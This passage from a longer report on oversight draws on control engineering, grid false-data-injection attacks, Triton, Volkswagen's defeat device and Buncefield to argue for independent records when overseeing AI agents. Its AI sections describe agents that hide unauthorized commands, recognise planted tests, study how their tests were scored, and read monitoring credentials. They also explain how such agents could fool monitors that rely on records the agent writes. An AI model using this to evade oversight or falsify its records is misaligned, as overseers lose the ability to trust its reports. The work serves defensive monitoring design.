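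The guarantee is less useful to an operator who needs an answer quickly, because it limits only average power over unlimited time, and false readings that last an hour have an average power of zero by that measure. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore also describe versions of the tests for limited periods, with a controlled false-alarm rate. The theorem also assumes that the devices receiving the commands carry them out correctly, and that the plant follows the linear model.

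### Keeping the attacker's model out of date

Watermarks fail if the attacker can read the commands and simulate how the plant would respond to them. Weerakkody and colleagues conclude that at least some commands must stay secret, for example through encryption. The random numbers used to create the watermarks must also be hard to predict. If the generator is weak, an insider could estimate past watermarks from old data, work out the generator's settings and predict every later watermark. In *Revisiting a Watermark Based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber Physical Attacks*, Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro found that Mo and Sinopoli's original scheme catches only attackers who don't try to learn the plant's model.

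An operator can respond by changing the plant so that the attacker's knowledge of it is out of date. Langner writes that any configuration change at Natanz would have made the pressure attack ineffective or, at worst for the attackers, crashed the attack's program. Iran did later change the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, though nothing in his account suggests that it meant this as a defence. Chen and colleagues apply the idea deliberately by varying the electrical properties of power lines.

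Weerakkody and colleagues propose attaching extra equipment with its own sensors to the plant. The equipment responds to the plant's state, but its settings change randomly at each step. The operator can reproduce the settings from a secret number shared with the equipment. An attacker who falsifies the ordinary readings must also falsify the extra ones, without knowing the settings that produced them.

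Weerakkody and colleagues tested this on the simulated tanks. An attacker who knew the settings at every step could move the water levels a long way without detection. When the attacker knew only how likely each setting was, the detector caught even small changes, at a threshold that allowed one false alarm in ten million. But that attacker did not try to learn the settings from the extra readings. The researchers had also not yet built the equipment.

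### Attacks that leave the watermark intact

Watermarks expose attackers who replace the readings, but an attacker who edits live readings can leave the watermark in them. *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011) describes how to do this with a model of the plant and the ability to alter both commands and readings.

Let u be the controller's command, P the plant's response to commands, and n everything else that affects the reading. The honest reading is Pu + n. The attacker adds v to the command, uses the model to calculate the effect Pv, and subtracts it from the reading:

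P(u + v) + n − Pv = Pu + n

The controller receives exactly what it would have received without the attack. A watermark is part of u, so its effect reaches the controller intact, and the attacker doesn't need to know the watermark exists.

Smith simulated this on an irrigation system with two canals. The attacker lowered the water in the first canal to 10 centimetres below the reported level. When the controller later raised its target from 0.64 to 0.94 metres, the reported level rose correctly to 0.94, but the real level rose only to 0.84. The main trace of the attack was a 3-centimetre deviation in the second canal's reading that lasted 10 minutes as the attack began. Smith judged that ordinary noise and changes in flow would hide it.

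Satchidanandan and Kumar's theorem still holds, because it assumes that commands reach the plant unaltered. Smith's attacker needs access to both commands and sensor readings, a plant that behaves close to linearly, and a reasonably accurate model of it. These requirements are demanding, but the attacker doesn't always need every channel. *A Dynamic Coding Scheme to Prevent Covert Cyber-Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) simulates an attack on one command channel and one sensor channel of a fighter aircraft. The sensor readings stayed close to zero while the aircraft's real state became unstable.

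The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) notes that such attacks can do unlimited damage if the attacker knows the plant perfectly. It describes a defence called multiplicative watermarking. A filter scrambles each reading before it travels over the network, and a second filter at the controller unscrambles it. An attacker who subtracts Pv from the scrambled signal no longer cancels the right amount. But scrambling does not help if the attacker alters what the sensor measures, for instance by heating a thermometer.

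Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012) prove a more general limit in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*. They call an attack undetectable if normal operation could have produced the same readings. In symbols, y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t, where y is the readings, u is now the attack, and x₁ and x₂ are two possible starting states. In a linear plant, a secret test signal adds the same amount to both sides of this equation, so they stay equal and no test signal can expose such an attack.

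The attackers in this theorem know the plant's model and its complete state at all times. Watermarks remain useful against attackers who know less or have less access, including anyone who relies on replay. Against the strongest attackers, the operator has to put some commands or sensors out of their reach.

### Planted events in software records

Old or invented data can pass a passive check, such as the residual test, because the check only measures whether the data are plausible. A secret challenge tests whether the data respond to the present state. Weerakkody and colleagues compare the watermark to a nonce, a random number that a computer includes in a message so that it can recognize the reply as new. A fresh reading can still be wrong, as Smith's canal shows.

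These papers deal with physical systems, so applying the principle to an AI agent's logs is an inference. No equation predicts how a small random change should alter a transcript. But an overseer can create events whose correct record is known in advance, insert them at random, and check that the record of each one arrives.

In the payment program, for example, a process hidden from the agent could occasionally break one refund calculation so that a known test must fail. If the dashboard stays green, something between the test and the dashboard has lost or changed the result. The check works whether the cause is a fault or a deliberate change. At FirstEnergy in 2003, a test alarm sent through the system every few minutes could have revealed that the alarms had frozen, because it would not have appeared on the operators' screens.

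The number of planted failures determines how much the overseer can conclude. If the channel independently drops 10% of failures, 29 planted failures have a 95% chance of revealing it, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. If all 300 planted failures arrive, the overseer can be about 95% confident that the channel drops less than 1% of such failures.

These figures assume that the agent can't tell planted failures from real ones. If it can, it may report the planted ones and hide the rest, just as an attacker who sees the watermark can produce the right response. Even if the schedule is secret, the agent may recognize planted bugs if they all look alike. The July 2026 agents studied how their test was scored, so an overseer should expect agents to look for such patterns. Asking an agent to copy a random code into its log doesn't prove much either, because it can do so without doing the work.

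Planted failures also make agents waste time on deliberate bugs, and the overseer has to keep those bugs out of the finished product.

The software counterpart of Smith's attack is an agent that reports every failed test but deletes the record of its own unauthorized commands. The overseer would see every planted failure, because the agent hides only those commands. Planting more failures would not expose the agent, but a separate record of its commands could.

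## How many sensors must be out of reach

Readings that an attacker cannot change limit which false reports will pass. For a power grid with a linear model, engineers can work out exactly how many such readings they need, and from which meters. A basic set is a group of just enough meters to determine the grid's state. Bobba, Rogers and colleagues (2010) showed in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that an operator can detect every stealthy injection if, and only if, the attacker cannot change the readings from at least one basic set.

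A stealthy injection adds Hc to the readings, where c is the error in the estimate, and it must leave every protected reading unchanged. If the protected meters determine the state, any nonzero c would change at least one of their readings, so no stealthy attack is possible. If they don't, some nonzero c changes none of their readings, and the attacker can inject Hc through the other meters.

Take the three meters again, reading x₁, x₂ and x₁ + x₂, with true flows of 10 and 5.

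| Protected meters | False readings that still pass |
|---|---|
| First only | 10, 8, 18 |
| Second only | 13, 5, 18 |
| Third only | 13, 2, 15 |
| Any two | None |

If the operator protects only the third meter, the attack described earlier still works because it keeps the total at 15. If the operator also protects the first meter, its reading of 10 and the total of 15 imply 5 on the second line, and any other reading for that line is inconsistent with the two protected meters.

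A grid with n unknowns therefore needs at least n protected meters, however many meters it has in total. They must also measure different things, because two protected meters on the first line would leave the second line's flow open to falsification.

"None" in the table means that the attacker cannot falsify readings without changing the residual. The attacker can still hide a small change within the tolerance for ordinary error. If only the second meter is unprotected, the operator can prevent this by ignoring that meter and estimating x₂ as the third reading minus the first. This estimate is less precise, with a typical error of 0.71 megawatts instead of 0.41.

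### Detecting corruption and correcting it

Suppose the operator has no protected meters and believes that an attacker can reach only a few, but doesn't know which ones. The important quantity is then the smallest number of readings that a change in the state can alter. Let d be this number, which is the minimum number of nonzero entries in Hx over all nonzero x.

False readings pass the test only if they match some other state, which requires altering at least d readings. The operator can therefore detect corruption of up to d − 1 meters.

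Correcting the readings is harder, because the operator has to work out which state is the real one. If two different states could each explain the readings with q meters wrong, the readings they predict differ at no more than 2q meters. When 2q is less than d, no two states are that close, so only one can explain the readings. The operator can therefore correct any number of corrupted meters below d/2.

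For the three meters, d is 2. Raising x₁ alone, for example, changes the first and third readings. The operator can therefore detect one corrupted meter but can't correct it, which is why the operator could tell from the readings 13, 5 and 15 that something was wrong but not which meter was at fault.

Adding a fourth meter that reads x₁ − x₂ raises d to 3. The operator can now detect two corrupted meters and correct one.

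| Corrupted meters | Readings | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 5, 15, 5 | All correct, flows 10 and 5 |
| First | 13, 5, 15, 5 | First meter wrong, flows 10 and 5 |
| First and third | 13, 5, 18, 5 | Fourth meter wrong, flows 13 and 5 |
| First, third and fourth | 13, 5, 18, 8 | All correct, flows 13 and 5 |

With two corrupted meters, automatic correction again discards an uncorrupted reading. Software that deletes the odd reading out can therefore handle only one corrupted meter, whereas an operator who sends someone to look can handle two.

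A badly chosen fourth meter adds much less. For example, a second meter on the first line leaves d at 2, because a change in x₂ alone still affects only two readings. The extra meter helps locate a fault in the first meter, but not in the second or third.

Large grids do poorly by this measure. Liu and colleagues' attack on the 300-bus grid used four meters, so d is at most 4 there. The operator can count on correcting only one corrupted meter, even with more than 800 surplus readings.

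In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) point out that the condition for correction is the same as for an error-correcting code, which adds redundant numbers to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A code's designer can choose the redundancy freely, whereas a grid operator has to take whatever the physics and the existing meters provide.

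### Readings taken over time

Sensors can provide more redundancy when the operator watches a changing system for a while. Suppose a tank has three level gauges, and the operator wants to know the level and how fast it is rising. Readings taken at a single moment don't show the rate, but two readings a minute apart from any one gauge give both the level and the rate. If at most one gauge is wrong, and two go from 4.0 to 4.1 metres while the third stays at 4.0, the operator can conclude that the third is wrong.

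Fawzi and colleagues give the general rule for linear systems. At each step, a table of numbers A turns the state x into the next state, Ax. A second table, C, determines what uncorrupted sensors would read, and the attacker adds e, so the operator receives Cx + e. The operator can correct q corrupted sensors if and only if every nonzero starting state would produce a nonzero reading on more than 2q sensors at some point during the observation period. In the tank, every nonzero state shows up on all three gauges within two readings, so the operator can correct one corrupted gauge. With n unknowns, taking more than n readings from each sensor never increases the number of corrupted sensors the operator can correct.

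*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the same rule in terms of removing sensors. A system is s-sparse observable if the operator could still determine its state after losing any s sensors. Correcting s corrupted sensors requires 2s-sparse observability, while detecting them requires only s-sparse observability. *Sensor Attack Detection Method for Encrypted State Observers* (2025) relies on this equivalence between detectability and s-sparse observability. The four-meter grid is 2-sparse observable because any two of its meters determine both flows, so the operator can again detect two corrupted meters or correct one.

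Both teams assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues argue that this is realistic when taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. The attacker may still choose when to falsify the readings from each of those sensors and by how much.

No system can tolerate corruption of half its sensors without some other source of trust. Suppose a tank has four gauges, two showing 4.0 metres and two showing 4.6. Either pair could be the uncorrupted one, and no calculation can tell which. An attacker who controls three gauges can make all three show a false 4.6, which a majority vote would then accept. Shoukry and Tabuada's condition implies the same limit, because correcting for corruption of half the sensors would require the operator to determine the state after removing all of them.

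Fawzi and colleagues also prove that almost all systems reach the highest whole number below half, in the sense that the exceptions would have zero probability if someone drew the numbers in A and C at random from a continuous range. Engineers don't choose these numbers at random, and a grid in which each meter responds to only a few unknowns can fall far short of that maximum.

An operator can sometimes change the system's behaviour instead of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant whose local controller has a secure wired link to the sensors, while a distant supervisor gets the same readings over an insecure network. They prove that if the controller can steer the whole state, a suitable control rule lets the supervisor correct the maximum number of corrupted readings. The engineers can still choose almost freely how quickly the plant settles.

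### Finding the corrupted sensors

Even when only one explanation fits, the software still has to find it. The most reliable method is to look for the smallest set of sensors whose corruption would explain all the readings. The software can do this with four meters by removing each one in turn, but when there are hundreds of meters and several are corrupted, there are too many combinations to try.

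*On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* (Mao, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) proves that this task is NP-hard. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Calculating how many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate is also hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues' direct method checks up to 2ᵖ combinations for p sensors, or about a quadrillion for 50.

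A faster method minimizes the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of meters that disagree. For several gauges on one tank, this means taking the median, which a single extreme reading can't move far. But the method can fail where an exhaustive search succeeds. If only the third of the four meters is corrupted and the readings are 10, 5, 18 and 5, the search identifies that meter. The faster method can't distinguish the true flows of 10 and 5 from false ones of 11.5 and 6.5, because the discrepancies add up to 3 in both cases.

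The state is easier to find in some systems that change over time. Mao and colleagues split the state into parts that evolve at different rates. If at least 2s + 1 sensors can observe each part and no more than s sensors are corrupted, software can find the state quickly. This doesn't help with a single snapshot of a grid, because nothing in it changes. Their proof that the problem is hard also uses a system whose state never changes.

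### Protecting meters on a budget

Finding a basic set is easy, because standard linear algebra will pick out n meters that measure different things, but protecting them all may be too expensive. A 118-bus grid would need 117 protected meters, one for each bus except the reference bus. An operator who can afford to protect only 20 has to choose the 20 whose protection would hamper an attacker most.

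In *Stealth Attacks and Protection Schemes for State Estimators in Power Systems*, Dán and Sandberg rate each meter by how many meters an attacker must alter to falsify its reading without triggering an alarm. On test grids with 14 and 118 buses, altering six others was enough for most meters. Their procedure finds the attacks that alter the fewest meters, protects the meter that the most attacks share, and repeats until the budget is spent.

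The 14-bus grid has 54 meters, and 13 of them must be protected for complete protection. Adding protected meters one at a time also reached complete protection with 13, so an operator who could protect only a few at first would not need extra ones later. There are about 1.1 trillion ways to choose 13 meters out of 54, and finding the easiest remaining attack can be a hard problem for each of them. Choosing meters one at a time avoids most of that work but does not guarantee the best choice in general.

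*Strategic protection against data injection attacks on power grids* (Kim and Poor, 2011) takes a similar approach with a different goal. According to a 2012 review by Cui, Han and colleagues, including Kim and Poor, the operator sets a minimum number of meters that any attacker should have to alter, then looks for the smallest protected set that achieves it. The software simulates attacks on each unknown, counts how often they use each meter, and protects the one used most.

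Protecting 25% of the readings on a 57-bus grid forced attackers to alter at least 15 meters, five times as many as without protection. Protecting only 10% of the readings made little difference on any of the test grids. Cui and colleagues suggest this is because many unknowns affect only a few meters, so each protected meter helps with only a small part of the grid.

An attacker who breaks into a substation's terminal may be able to alter all the readings that pass through it. Dán and Sandberg therefore also count whole substations, assuming one at each bus. Protecting four substations secured the 14-bus grid, and protecting 34 secured the 118-bus grid. Each unprotected substation must have a protected neighbour, or an attacker could falsify its state by altering readings there and at the substations around it. Meeting this condition isn't always enough, because another choice of four substations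 on the 14-bus grid met it and still allowed an attack through three unprotected substations.

Protecting only some of the substations did little, because easy attacks remained until the protection was nearly complete. An operator who can afford to protect only half the necessary substations may do better to guard one important quantity well than to spread the protection across the grid.

### Adding secure sensors

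Operators can also install new sensors. A phasor measurement unit (PMU) measures the timing of the alternating voltage and current at one point in the grid. It uses a satellite clock so that operators can compare readings from distant places. The linear model's unknowns are the voltage angles at the buses, and a PMU can measure one of them directly.

In the three-meter example, suppose the operator has protected only the third meter and then adds a secure meter on the first line. The attacker can no longer falsify x₁, and the protected total then determines x₂ as well. Bobba and colleagues also consider independently verifying some of the unknowns as well as protecting meters, and Kim and Poor give a step-by-step procedure for placing secure PMUs.

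Cui and colleagues note that PMUs cost more than ordinary meters and usually send their data over encrypted links. They rightly call the perfectly secure units in the analysis "idealized". *Unobservable False Data Injection Attacks against PMUs* (2018) points out that attackers can compromise PMUs too, and that a scheme relying on compromised PMUs no longer prevents false data injection.

### Fewer sensors for a narrower question

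An overseer who doesn't need to know the whole state can rely on fewer protected sensors. With only the third meter protected, the readings 13, 2 and 15 pass even though the first two are false. But if the operator only wants to know whether the third line is overloaded, the third reading is enough, because 15 is correct.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) applies this idea to mobile networks run by a machine-learned controller. A monitor watches the network and hands control to a simpler, verified program when conditions approach a safety limit. Many of its measurements come from phones, which an attacker can control. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, the monitor can tolerate q corrupted channels if and only if the remaining channels still determine the safety-relevant quantity after any 2q channels are removed.

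On the example network, a monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to determine the complete state, two if it only had to detect an outage in a particular cell, and three if it watched the total load.

Knowing which channels to trust made a bigger difference. Counters inside the base station are out of the phones' reach. With three trusted counters, the system could tolerate six corrupted channels instead of two, because the counters determined the state by themselves even if all the untrusted channels were false. These counters are the counterpart of Bobba and colleagues' basic set, and the limit of one half no longer applies.

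Al-Eryani also considers monitors that read only the messages of the agents they supervise. The agents can then reach every channel, so the tolerable number is zero, however well the monitor catches honest mistakes. An overseer who relies on test output, a log and a closing message has no protected record if the same AI agent can write all three. Rerunning the tests on a machine the agent can't reach would provide one. This could show whether the refunds pass the tests, but not which other commands the agent ran.

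### What the calculations assume

All these counts depend on an accurate model, and a tiny error in it can change them. Suppose the fourth meter in the example also reads x₁ + x₂, duplicating the third. Then d is 2 and the operator can't correct any corruption. If someone enters the fourth meter's reading in the model as x₁ + 1.001x₂, d becomes 3, which implies that the operator can correct one corrupted meter. But that correction could depend on noticing a difference of 0.003 megawatts between meters with typical errors of 0.5 megawatts.

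Al-Eryani found the same problem in the mobile network, where an error of a fraction of a percent in the model changed the calculated tolerance by a factor of three. A count of how many corruptions can be tolerated should therefore come with a margin showing how visible the remaining evidence would be.

Correction without protected sensors also requires a reliable upper limit on how many sensors the attacker controls. The operator can't work out that limit from the readings. In the four-meter table, readings of 13, 5, 18 and 5 could mean that one meter is corrupted or that two are, and the operator who assumes only one is corrupted gets the wrong flows. The operator has to base the limit on knowledge of who can access which sensors, including whether one weakness could expose several at once.

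Finally, the protection has to work, and encryption alone isn't enough. Al-Eryani gives the example of a device that deliberately creates poor radio conditions and then reports them truthfully, which no check on the message would flag. Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath (2015), in *Jamming aided Generalized Data Attacks*, add that attackers who can't change a protected reading may still be able to block it. The remaining readings may then no longer include a basic set, so a missing reading from a protected meter should raise an alarm.

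## What makes a second sensor independent in practice

A second sensor protects an overseer only if whatever defeats the first is unlikely to defeat the second too. Suppose two sensors each fail 1% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both fail at once 1% of 1% of the time, or 0.01%. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from something that disables both, such as a power cut, those shared failures alone disable both sensors 0.1% of the time.

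Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that several components fail within a limited time for the same underlying reason. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, use a standard model in which β is the share of failures with a common cause. If each sensor fails with probability p, two sensors fail together with a probability of roughly

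βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures from a shared cause, and the second covers coincidental failures. With p at 1% and β at 10%, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. The table extends the calculation to three sensors.

| Failures with a common cause | Two sensors fail together | Three sensors fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 6% | 1 in 1,450 | 1 in 1,660 |
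| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 15% | 1 in 640 | 1 in 670 |

Once there is a common cause of failure, the third sensor adds very little. It adds somewhat more in practice than in the model, where a shared cause always disables every sensor, because some sensors often survive real events.

The 6% and 15% are real figures for instruments that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow in Norway's oil and gas industry. Engineers had assumed 6%. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notices from six installations and suggested 15%, which more than doubles the estimated chance that two instruments fail together.

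Many of the causes were ordinary mistakes repeated on several sensors. Nine level sensors used a measuring principle that didn't suit their vessels, five pressure sensors had the wrong calibration, and three had their measuring range set backwards. Sensors that share a mistake like this can agree with each other and all be wrong. Somebody discovered two more faulty pressure sensors by chance, after noticing that the control room showed lower values than the gauges on the equipment.

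The 15% is a rough estimate. For level sensors, 13 of the 54 dangerous hidden failures came from three events, and estimates of β ranged from 13% to 24% depending on the formula. The installations also differed widely. The count includes sensors that failed together but served different safety functions, so it may overstate the risk for a particular pair.

### What two sensors can share

A calibration error on one sensor becomes a common-cause failure if the same technician calibrates all the others the same way. Hauge and colleagues call the error the root cause and the shared technician the coupling factor. The table lists seven things that sensors often share, with a test for each.

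| Shared | How one cause defeats both sensors | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Power | A supply fails | Cut each supply in turn and see whether the other sensor keeps reporting |
| Network | A switch fails, or an intruder gets in | Disconnect one sensor's network, then try to reach the other sensor from it |
| Software | Both run the same faulty code | List the components they have in common and give both the same awkward inputs |
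| Supplier | A design defect or bad update reaches both | Trace parts and updates to their makers, and update one sensor first |
| Credentials | One stolen password opens both | Use each account that can change one sensor to try to change the other |
| Maintenance | A technician repeats a mistake | Have different people service them on different days and check each other's work |
| Calibration data | Both rely on the same wrong reference | Compare both with a reference that neither was set by |

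Engineers already use checklists of this kind. The general safety standard IEC 61508 has about 40 yes-or-no questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training, and the answers determine a β of 1% to 10% for sensors. Hauge and colleagues found this β too insensitive, because an engineer can add real separation between two sensors without changing it. They also think 10% may be too low a maximum for some equipment.

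All these percentages describe accidental failures. An attacker will look for a shared cause and exploit it, so a low β doesn't show that two sensors are safe from attack if one password opens both. This is why it mattered in July 2026 that OpenAI's agents could read credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors.

Software checks can look more independent than they are. If a developer reruns the payment program's forty tests on a second machine, but both machines fetch the test files from a folder the agent can edit, a change to those files can make both report the same false pass. Two copies of one AI model are also likely to miss the same things. This is a reason for caution about the July investigation, in which a model under investigation did most of the reading.

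### Safety systems and the Triton attack

Refineries and chemical plants separate the equipment that runs the process from the equipment that stops it in an emergency. The emergency equipment, called a safety instrumented system, has its own sensors, controllers and valves, and shuts the plant down when a reading crosses a limit. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, requires enough separation that a fault in an ordinary control system cannot compromise the safety system. Engineers who want both systems to share a sensor must first show that the risk is acceptable.

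Suppose a tank's gauge sticks once in ten years, and the control system then overfills the tank. A separate shutdown switch that fails 1% of the time would let through one overflow in 1,000 years. If the switch takes its reading from the same gauge, the tank will overflow every ten years, however reliable the rest of the safety system is. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) attribute the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software to a failure to address the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

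An intruder can sometimes reach separate equipment too. In 2017, attackers installed malware called Triton on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), they got in through the plant's office network, moved to the control network, and then reached the safety system. Triton gave them complete remote control of that system. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* summarizes a US indictment alleging that they designed the malware to let the plant run unsafely while appearing to run normally.

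The attack failed because the malware had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, and the investigation that followed found the intruders. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* traces the shutdown to a comparison of the code on redundant units. That comparison detects differences between units, so it would probably have found nothing if the attackers had loaded the same working code onto all of them.

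Most of the FBI's advice is meant to close the path the attackers took. The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their engineering workstations to any other network. Other software that needs data from the safety system should get it through a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in. The FBI also recommends that operators' screens show an alarm whenever the physical key switch on a controller is set to "program".

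Even imperfect separation can slow an attacker down. CERT-EU (2019), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions, passed on a report that the same group had allegedly spent almost a year inside another facility's networks before it reached the safety system's workstation. A delay that long gives defenders a lot of time to catch an intruder if they are monitoring the network.

### A car that recognized its test

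Accurate instruments can mislead an overseer if the monitored system can detect when they are measuring. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected official emissions tests. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software fully turned on the emissions controls only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard.

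Volkswagen's software used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time, and air pressure to detect emissions tests. These inputs closely tracked the official test procedure, according to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The exhaust really was cleaner during the test, so nobody had to tamper with an instrument. The EPA also tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory and found no sign of the problem.

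The discovery came from outside the official system. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three European diesels (a Jetta, a Passat and a BMW X5). They put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads, where the steering wheel turns and the speed varies with traffic. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that the 2014 measurements found raised emissions in both older and newer Volkswagen models, even though the two cleaned their exhaust differently.

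The road tests showed that something was wrong but not what was causing it. According to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, California and federal regulators investigated further and demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using the software. Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* puts the number of US cars that might be affected at roughly 482,000. Shared software helped the investigators here, because testing a handful of cars was enough to raise suspicion about all of them.

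Volkswagen's software couldn't change the readings from the researchers' equipment, and it couldn't recognize the drive as a test. An overseer of an AI agent needs both conditions to hold. If the agent can tell a test from real work, even a record it can't alter will show only how it behaves in tests.

### Two sensors on one tank

At the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England, a fuel tank had two sensors of different kinds, and both failed on the same night. The regulators' 2011 report, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes what happened. On the evening of December 10, 2005, petrol started flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. A gauge sent the level to a screen in the control room. Higher up, an independent switch was supposed to sound an alarm and stop the flow if the petrol reached it.

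At 3:05 a.m. the level on the screen stopped rising, but the tank kept filling. The control room had three alarms for successively higher levels, but none sounded because all three used the reading from the stuck gauge. The switch didn't respond either. By 5:37 petrol was spilling from the roof, and a cloud of vapour spread to about 360 metres across. It exploded just after 6:01, injuring more than 40 people, and the fire lasted five days.

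The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Sometimes the supervisors freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the contractor, but nobody found out why it kept sticking.

The switch had a test lever, and a padlock to hold the lever in its working position after testing. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, so they didn't fit it. Without it, the lever could stay in, or drop into, a position that disabled the switch.

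The switch was tested periodically, but each test could show that it worked and then leave it unable to work. HSE's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* warned other sites to lock the lever back in position after every test. Buncefield also had an untested backup, a red emergency stop button on the control room screen that was meant to close the tank valves. Nobody had ever connected it, and several supervisors didn't know that.

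Frequent tests limit how long a fault can stay hidden. If a backup develops a hidden fault once in ten years and staff test it once a year, each fault stays hidden for about six months on average, so the backup doesn't work about 5% of the time. Monthly tests would reduce that to about 0.4%. But if the test disables the backup, testing more often doesn't help.

The gauge and the switch looked independent because they worked in different ways and failed for different technical reasons. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the site had no effective system for logging faults in either. The COMAH Competent Authority adds that each device's faults left the site more dependent on the other device, yet managers never considered the two together.

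The pipeline's flow data, a third source of information, could have exposed the stuck gauge. The pipeline carried about 550 cubic metres an hour for most of the time between the display freezing and the petrol spilling, so roughly 1.4 million litres entered the tank while the displayed level stayed flat. But other people controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors at the depot could not see this data. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the gauge system could also compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement and raise an alarm if they differed. Apparently nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

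The COMAH Competent Authority concluded that protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not rely on operators responding to alarms. The investigation board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* also favours independent, automatic overflow prevention.

### Guidance for AI in industrial plants

Government agencies now apply similar principles to AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, wrote joint guidance on this with other US agencies and counterparts in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

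Under the guidance, operators should control who can view or change the data that AI systems use, and protect it against deliberate poisoning. Its worked example, a maintenance system for a generator, includes a requirement to log every access and change. Staff should also be able to check an AI system's output by other means, such as separate vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings, or their own eyes and ears. For example, a technician can hear that a pump is running badly without relying on data that the AI can change.

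The guidance recommends that operators record the AI's inputs and outputs, log its actions under an identity that no person or other machine uses, and keep people involved in important decisions. It urges the most caution about AI that directly controls equipment, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Where AI changes control settings, the guidance recommends using safety limits or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention. Every such system also needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual control.

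The guidance's firmest restriction is that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because they can be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information. It also favors sending data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI lasting access back in, the same idea as the FBI's one-way gateway.

This is advice, not regulation, and it contains no measurements of how well its recommendations work. The main risks it covers are errors, gradual loss of accuracy and outside attackers. It does not list the risk of an AI falsifying its own records, although separate sensors and one-way links would help against that too.

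### What independence costs

Each extra sensor costs money, can raise false alarms, and gives an intruder another device to attack. Engineers accept all three points and have an answer to each.

An independent check can be much simpler than the system it watches. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "guards", small external systems that keep a process within safe limits. A guard for a nuclear reactor needs only a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity. Buying the second sensor may not be the hard part. Buncefield already had one, but lacked a padlock and people who knew what the padlock was for. The judge who sentenced the companies blamed slackness and complacency more than cost-cutting.

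The rate of false alarms depends on the rule for combining the sensors' votes. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal days, and a tenth of each kind of error comes from a cause the sensors share.

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Missed emergencies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.11% | 1.9% |
| Both of two sensors | 1.9% | 0.11% |
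| Any two of three sensors | 0.12% | 0.12% |

With two sensors, the engineer has to choose between missing more emergencies and raising more false alarms. Adding a third sensor and taking a majority vote reduces both, which justifies the third sensor's cost even though it does little to prevent all the sensors from failing together. But as with the meters and tank gauges, voting fails against an attacker who controls most of the sensors.

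The concern that a second sensor gives attackers a new point of entry is harder to dismiss, since Triton's target was itself a safeguard. One-way links help because they let a sensor report without accepting commands. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers treat every safeguard as a possible source of new hazards. If they add a fire suppression system to an aircraft's electronics bay, they must also consider what happens when that system fails, and they repeat the analysis until they find no new problems. Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians who maintain many kinds of device become less familiar with each one and make more mistakes. They still favour mixing measurement principles for liquid levels, where no single principle works in every condition, but see less benefit for pressure sensors.

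These answers are weaker for general-purpose AI because its developers often don't know where people will use it or what harm it could do there, whereas engineers know which pressures a reactor can stand. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty but criticize the AI safety frameworks they examined for relying on changes to the model itself, which they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. A narrow guard is often possible for a particular use. In the payment program, for example, the bank could enforce a limit on total refunds that wouldn't depend on anything the agent wrote.

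## Looking for tampering inside the AI system

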